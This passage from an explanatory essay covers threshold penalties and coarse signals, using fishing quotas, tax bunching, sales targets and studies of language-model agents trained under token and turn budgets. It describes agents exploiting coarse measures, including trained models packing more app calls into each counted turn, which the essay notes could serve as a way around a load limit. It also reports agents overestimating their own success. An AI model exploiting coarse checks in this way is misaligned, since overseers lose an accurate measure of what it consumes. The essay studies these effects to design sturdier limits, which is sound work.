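- Acting without a check earns $10p-30(1-p)$ on average.
- Checking first earns $10p-1$, because the agent then acts only if it is safe.
- Doing nothing earns 0.

Checking is best if $p$ is between 10 and about 97 percent. Below 10 percent, the action is so unlikely to be safe that a check isn't worthwhile, and above about 97 percent, the agent is sure enough to go ahead without one. But if the limit must hold in every run, no gain can make up for a violation, so the agent has to check unless it is certain.

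*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests whether a language model can make this kind of decision. One of several boxes contains a prize, and the model can open a box immediately or first check whether the prize is in it. Each check multiplies the prize's value by $\gamma$. With two boxes, one check reveals where the prize is, guaranteeing a payoff of $\gamma$. The model should therefore open a box without checking only if its chance of being right is above $\gamma$.

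Ding and colleagues use the same rule for three boxes, where it can recommend too many checks. With probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent and $\gamma=0.5$, opening the likeliest box earns 0.40 on average, but checking it first earns 0.35, because two candidates remain if that box is empty. A small model, Qwen3-8B, could do the reasoning but needed the right probabilities. It followed the rule in 94 percent of cases when it was given them and in 23 percent when it was not.

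Agents often estimate their own reliability inaccurately. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to predict their success on 100 software repairs. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro put its chances at 99 percent on average, but it succeeded 22 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, an agent this overconfident would skip the check that could correct its estimate and lose about 21 per action, whereas checking first would earn it 1.2.

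A check is also useful only if its result depends on whether something is wrong. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of each model review the finished repair. The GPT-5.2 Codex reviewer estimated a 73 percent chance of success on average, but only 35 percent of repairs succeeded. Telling reviewers to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. It lowered GPT's confidence in good and bad repairs by almost the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart. Correcting the original estimates with a formula fitted to past results worked better. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

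For token budgets, a separate program can make the estimate with less computation than the agent. Ouyang and colleagues' statistical model uses no tokens and needs about 33 milliseconds of computation per run, even if it updates its forecast after every step. In a replay of recorded software repairs, stopping rules based on its forecasts used 21.3 percent fewer tokens than fixed budgets and let the same share of runs finish. The replay did not measure how many of those runs had solved their task.

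## How a coarse signal can be exploited near a threshold

An agent that knows its own status well can use that knowledge for more than staying within a limit. The customer who returned a rental car with 45 litres in the tank *exploited* the firm's coarse gauge. An agent exploits a signal in this sense when it takes advantage of the signal reading the same everywhere in a cell by moving to the cell's most profitable point. A learning algorithm that repeats whatever has earned the most can find such points by trial and error, without any intention to cheat.

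An agent's behavior near a threshold depends on how precisely it knows its status and how finely the penalty varies with that status.

### A fishing boat with a quota

Suppose a fishing boat has a quota of 6 tonnes a day. If it lands $x$ tonnes, the fish sell for $20-x$ per tonne, so the crew earns $x(20-x)$ and one more tonne adds about $20-2x$. Without a quota, the crew would land 10 tonnes and earn 100. At the quota, it earns 84, and another tonne would add about 8.

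The crew's knowledge is fine if the crew has an exact scale. It is coarse if the crew can only estimate, so that the catch is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 tonne of the crew's target. The penalty is fine if it grows with the excess and coarse if it is the same for any excess. The table shows the crew's best choice and its average earnings after penalties.

| Crew's knowledge | Fine of 4 per tonne over | Fine of 40 per tonne over | Fixed fine of 30 |
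|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Lands 8, earns 88 | Lands 6, earns 84 | Lands 6, earns 84 |
| Within 1 tonne | Aims for 8, earns 87.7 | Aims for 5.45, earns 76.9 | Aims for 5, earns 74.7 |

A crew with an exact scale that faces a graded fine keeps fishing as long as another tonne is worth more than it adds to the fine. At 4 per tonne over the quota, the crew stops at 8 tonnes, which is 2 tonnes too many. Any rate above 8 per tonne would keep the crew to its quota of 6 tonnes.

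With a fixed fine, the same crew stops at the threshold. Landing 6.1 tonnes would leave it with about 55 instead of 84, and even the best catch above the quota, 10 tonnes, would leave only 70. But if the fine were 12, the crew would land 10 tonnes and earn 88. Exceeding the quota by more doesn't increase the fine, so a fixed fine that is too low leads to a large violation instead of a small one. To prevent this here, the fine has to exceed 16.

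The crew gains more if the inspector's scale is also coarse. If it rounds down to whole tonnes, every catch from 6 to just under 7 tonnes reads as 6. The crew then lands just under 7 tonnes, earns about 91 and never pays a fine.

When the crew can only estimate its catch, a steep graded fine makes it aim below the quota. For a target $m$ between 5 and 7 tonnes, the average excess is $(m-5)^2/4$. At a fine of 40 per tonne, the best target is 5.45 tonnes, and the crew still exceeds the quota on 23 percent of days. At 12 per tonne, the best target is 6.25 tonnes, which is above the quota. If the crew aims for exactly 6 tonnes, only half its catches are too large, so it pays the fine on only half of each extra tonne on average. The rate therefore has to exceed 16 per tonne before the crew aims below the quota, while 8 is enough to stop a crew with an exact scale.

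A crew that can only estimate its catch and faces a fixed fine aims for 5 tonnes, so that every possible catch is within the quota. The catch then drifts within the cell from 4 to 6 tonnes. The crew would prefer to be at the top of the cell, but it cannot tell where in the cell its catch is. Having only an estimate also raises the fixed fine needed for compliance from 16 to 25. At a fine of 20, a crew with an exact scale obeys the quota, while a crew that can only estimate does better by ignoring it and landing about 10 tonnes.

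An agent that can test a coarse signal repeatedly does not have to drift. Suppose a lamp lights when a fishing boat's hold contains more than 6 tonnes, and the crew can throw fish back before the inspector arrives. The crew can load until the lamp lights and then remove one crate, which puts the catch just under the threshold even though the signal has only two levels.

### Gathering at tax thresholds

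In a whole fleet, the two kinds of fine leave different patterns. Let each boat have its own preferred catch $z$, and let it earn $x(2z-x)$ from $x$ tonnes. Under a fixed fine $F$, a boat that would like to exceed the quota stays at 6 tonnes if

$$(z-6)^2<F .$$

With $F=30$, every boat that prefers between 6 and about 11.5 tonnes lands exactly 6, and no boat lands an amount between those two. With a graded fine of 8 per tonne, only boats that prefer between 6 and 10 tonnes land exactly 6. Boats that prefer more than 10 tonnes land 4 tonnes less than they would like, so there is no gap in the catches above the quota.

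Tax economists look for these patterns, which they call *bunching*, in income distributions. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) defines a *kink* as a point where the tax rate on additional income jumps and a *notch* as a point where the total tax owed jumps. A kink therefore corresponds to the graded fine and a notch to the fixed one.

Kinks often have little visible effect. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found bunching in US tax returns at the income where people start to owe income tax and, only among the self-employed, at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners. Saez found none at the other kinks in the schedule.

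Notches have a much larger effect. In Pakistan, crossing into a higher tax bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income. Suppose the rate rises from 5 to 10 percent at an income of 100,000. Someone at the threshold keeps 95,000, and would have to earn about 105,600 to keep that much under the higher rate. Anyone earning between those two amounts could work less and have more money. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found large, sharp bunching just below such thresholds and fewer people than expected just above them.

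Even so, about 90 percent of wage earners in these ranges, and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed, did not respond to the notch. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without the obstacles that kept people from responding, bunching would be ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. People with experience of filing tax returns were less likely to end up in these ranges, which suggests that some people did not respond because they did not know the schedule.

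The effect of knowledge is easier to see in the United States, where *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) compared places under the same federal tax credit. In Chicago, 7.4 percent of claimants were self-employed and reported exactly the income that maximizes their payment. In Rapid City, South Dakota, the share was 0.6 percent. People who moved to areas where more claimants did this began to report incomes closer to that point, while people who moved away from such areas kept reporting incomes near it. We would expect this asymmetry if people learn about the threshold and then remember it.

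Wage earners usually cannot choose their earnings exactly. They are like the crew that can only estimate its catch. Chetty and colleagues found that wage earners' incomes spread out around the most profitable range instead of forming a spike. The self-employed have much more control, mainly because they can change what they report without changing what they earn.

### Why salespeople watch their quotas

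A salesperson with a monthly target can also shift sales from one month to another. Suppose the bonus is 100 for ten sales in a month. On the last day, someone with nine sales gains 100 from one more, while someone with four or twelve gains nothing and does better to save the sale for next month.

Sales at manufacturing firms are consistent with this. In *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, Oyer found that, beyond ordinary seasonal variation, sales are highest at the end of the fiscal year and lowest at the start. Many industries also charge lower prices towards the end of the fiscal year, but this explains only part of the pattern.

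A firm's sales could rise at the end of the year because salespeople move orders between years or because they work harder as the deadline approaches. The marketing researcher Steenburgh found that bonuses mainly lead to harder work. A target can therefore be worth having even if people exploit it. *Nonlinear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, by Freeman, Huang and Li, studies a Chinese insurance firm that raised both its sales targets and the rewards for reaching them. Its agents bunched at the targets and gamed the system in other ways, but the gains in productivity were far larger than the losses from this behavior.

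Thresholds can also attract people for reasons other than money. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2025) note that reaching a level of performance may have psychological value. In the small retail teams they studied, daily sales bunched at a fixed bonus, as expected, but also at points where the commission rate rose. A team that cared only about money would avoid stopping at those points, because the next sale pays more than the last one. Bunching among people therefore doesn't always show that they are maximizing their pay.

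In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), the economist Bengt Holmström uses the example of a salesperson to explain why a contract that works well in theory can fail in practice. In an example by James Mirrlees, a worker chooses once how hard to work, and output equals that effort plus normally distributed noise. A nearly ideal contract pays a fixed wage and imposes a harsh punishment if output falls below a very low cutoff. Output that low is strong evidence of low effort, so hard workers are rarely punished. But Holmström argues that such a contract performs poorly if the worker learns something before deciding how hard to work. A salesperson who can see the month's sales so far can choose to work only when they are close to the cutoff.

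Paying the same amount for every sale removes this opportunity, because the pay for a sale no longer depends on how many came before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, prove that this linear scheme is optimal for an agent who acts repeatedly and sees the whole history. This is partly because the agent has many possible strategies and can use them to exploit complicated, nonlinear rules. If the employer sees only a coarse total such as revenue or profit, the best scheme is linear in that total. The employer therefore does not need to see the agent's progress in as much detail as the agent does.

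The proof needs strong assumptions. Edmans and Gabaix, in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, list a particular form of risk aversion, effort that costs the agent money, normally distributed noise and continuous time.

The result also concerns motivating effort, which is a different problem from enforcing a limit. A charge of 8 per tonne from the first tonne would make the boat land exactly 6 tonnes, with no threshold to exploit. But a boat with a preferred catch of 12 tonnes would land 8 tonnes under the same charge. A designer can set a linear charge to get the average catch right, but an almost-sure constraint needs a mechanism that keeps every boat to at most 6 tonnes.

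### Training language models with steps and slopes

Developers face the same choice between fixed and graded penalties when they train language models to stay within a budget. Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of doing so on the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. The models solved tasks by writing programs that used simulated apps, with a budget of tokens, app calls or turns. They also carried out instructions in a simple grid world with a budget of turns.

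Every model received its exact total and remaining budget throughout, but this did little to keep untrained models within it. Across the token budgets, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its runs. Within a budget of 36 turns, it solved 37 percent of the app tasks, and the smaller model solved 19 percent. Training on task success alone improved the results, but the models still often overspent. Like the crew with an exact scale and no fine, these models had exact information but no incentive to stay within the limit.

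A successful run within budget normally earned a reward of 1, and a failed one earned 0. The table shows what a successful run earned if it went over budget, for seven of the ten methods. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of tasks that each method's models solved within budget and the best method's share at each budget.

| Penalty | Reward at 10% over budget | Reward at twice the budget | Average gap to the best |
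|---|---|---|---|
| Step plus slope | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.92 |
| Step to zero | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Slope from the first unit spent | 0.45 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Curved slope past the budget | 0.90 | 0.24 | 3.82 |
| Exponential decay past the budget | 0.82 | 0.14 | 4.32 |
| Step to −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Straight slope past the budget | 0.95 | 0.50 | 14.01 |

The simple step to zero did nearly as well as the best method and better than every purely graded penalty. The straight slope did by far the worst, probably because it was too gentle. A success at twice the budget still earned half the full reward, while a failure within the budget earned nothing, so going over budget raised the expected reward whenever it made success likely enough. The fine of 4 per tonne has the same problem. The two curved penalties took away more of the reward for large overruns and did much better. Lamb and colleagues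 did not test a steeper straight slope, so their results are stronger evidence against this slope than against slopes in general.

A step can also be too weak. One method used only a step, which started at zero and grew while the model overspent in more than 5 percent of runs. The method's average gap was 7.46 points.

Beyond the budget, a step gives the agent no reason to prefer a small overrun to a large one, but Lamb and colleagues found that overruns stayed comparatively small under both the step to zero and the step to −1. One possible reason is that under the step to zero, an overspending run loses its whole reward, so a model gains nothing by planning to overspend. The boat's crew, by contrast, pays a fine of 12 and goes on to land 10 tonnes because the extra fish are worth more than the fine. The overruns that remain under the step to zero may mostly be misjudgements.

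The step to −1 generally produced the highest compliance but solved fewer tasks within budget. Under this penalty, failing within the budget scores better than succeeding slightly over it, and Lamb and colleagues suggest that this made the models hesitant near the limit. Even a model with an exact count can't predict exactly how many tokens its next turn will take, so it must partly estimate, as the crew does, and it holds back more when the penalty is harsher.

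A slope can also give the model more to learn from. As in the training with the automatic harm judge, the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts if they all earn the same reward. At tight budgets early in training, all eight may exceed the budget. A step to zero then gives them all the same reward, while a slope still gives less to those that went further over. This could explain why adding a slope to a step might help, although the difference in the table is only 0.41 points.

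That difference is too small to show which of the two is better. Most comparisons used a single training run per method, and the table gives no confidence intervals. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the training with the straight slope, the three runs differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. The straight slope still generally did worse than the curved one, except at generous budgets.

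The results weaken one argument against step penalties, that agents will overspend wildly once they exceed the limit. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, because the counter was exact, unlike the inspector who reads 6.9 tonnes as 6, and the budget limited the same quantity that the test measured. A model that spent all of its budget therefore did nothing wrong.

The budget was measured in turns, a coarse unit, and the trained models made use of this. A turn counted as one unit whether the model called one app function or several. Models trained only on task success made about one call per turn. Those trained with a step to zero, a curved slope, or a step plus a slope made around 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, and about 1.5 to 1.6 with a looser budget of 32. The instructions had told them to do this, so they were using the budget efficiently. If the developer had wanted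 to limit the load on the apps, the same behaviour would have been a way around the limit, much like keeping each use too small for a counter to record.

### Making a threshold harder to exploit

Replacing a step at a threshold with a slope can remove bunching. In 2008, Pakistan let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and one with kinks, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks. Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching at the old thresholds disappeared and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), the published version of their study, calls notches inefficient because they cause large distortions even among people who respond little to tax rates.

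But less bunching does not mean better compliance. A slope holds an agent at a limit only if it is steeper than the agent's gain from going further, which differs between agents. At the quota, the boat in the example gains 8 from another tonne, while the boat with a preferred catch of 12 tonnes gains 12. A step has the advantage that the enforcer only needs to know whether the agent exceeded the limit, while a slope requires measuring by how much. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) considers why tax systems still have so many notches.

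Combining a fixed fine (a step) with a per-tonne fine (a slope) can keep the crew within its quota of 6 tonnes when neither fine would alone. With a fixed fine of 10, the crew lands 10 tonnes and earns 90. With a fine of 4 for each tonne above the quota, it lands 8 and earns 88. With both, it can earn at most 78 above the quota, so it stops at 6 tonnes and earns 84. The slope reduces the most the crew can gain by exceeding the quota from 16 to 4, which is less than the fixed fine of 10.

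Another remedy is to make the threshold random. Suppose the inspector draws it each day from between 5 and 7 tonnes, after the catch, and the fine is 30. The expected fine then rises by 15 for each tonne above 5, as a graded fine would, even though the inspector still needs to know only whether the catch is over the threshold. Because 15 is more than another tonne is worth to the crew, it stops at 5, the lowest possible threshold, instead of 6, and leaves a tonne of its quota unused. A wider range is worse. If the threshold lies between 4 and 8, the expected fine rises by only 7.5 per tonne, and the crew does best to land 10 tonnes and pay the fine.

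Random thresholds also punish some crews for bad luck. In Holmström's basic model, randomizing an agent's pay is usually a mistake, because a fixed amount that the agent values equally would cost the employer less. If the enforcer can measure the excess, a graded fine can therefore give the same incentive without the added randomness. A secret but fixed threshold is a poor substitute for a random one, since an agent that can try different amounts will eventually find it.

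Hysteresis, which prevents chattering, is less useful against exploitation. Suppose the fine is 10, and a boat that exceeds its quota has a quota of 5 until it has complied for a day. A crew that lands 10 tonnes one day and 5 the next earns 165 in total, less than the 168 it would earn by landing 6 on both days. But a crew that lands 10 tonnes every day earns 90 each day and never complies with the lower quota. Hysteresis therefore deters occasional violations but not constant ones, and it doesn't affect a crew that stays just under the threshold.

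The enforcer could instead hide some of what it sees from the agent. Crews that cannot weigh their catch do not gather at the quota, and the Mirrlees contract works only while the worker cannot watch the total. But hiding the weight costs the boat about 9 a day under a fixed fine of 30, and it leads the crew to give up on the quota when the fine is between 16 and 25. In the double-pendulum experiment, Sootla and colleagues also found that an agent did its task much worse when its budget was hidden from it. Agents may also learn what they were not shown. Among US tax filers, bunching almost tripled between 1996 and 2009 as more people learned about the tax credit. Hiding information is hardest when the agent can reconstruct it, as a language model can by counting its own tokens.

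If the enforcer's scale is coarse, moving the threshold may be enough, without getting a better scale. The inspector whose scale rounds down can accept only readings up to 5, which correspond to catches below 6 tonnes. The crew will still catch as much as the accepted readings allow, but that limit is now at the quota.
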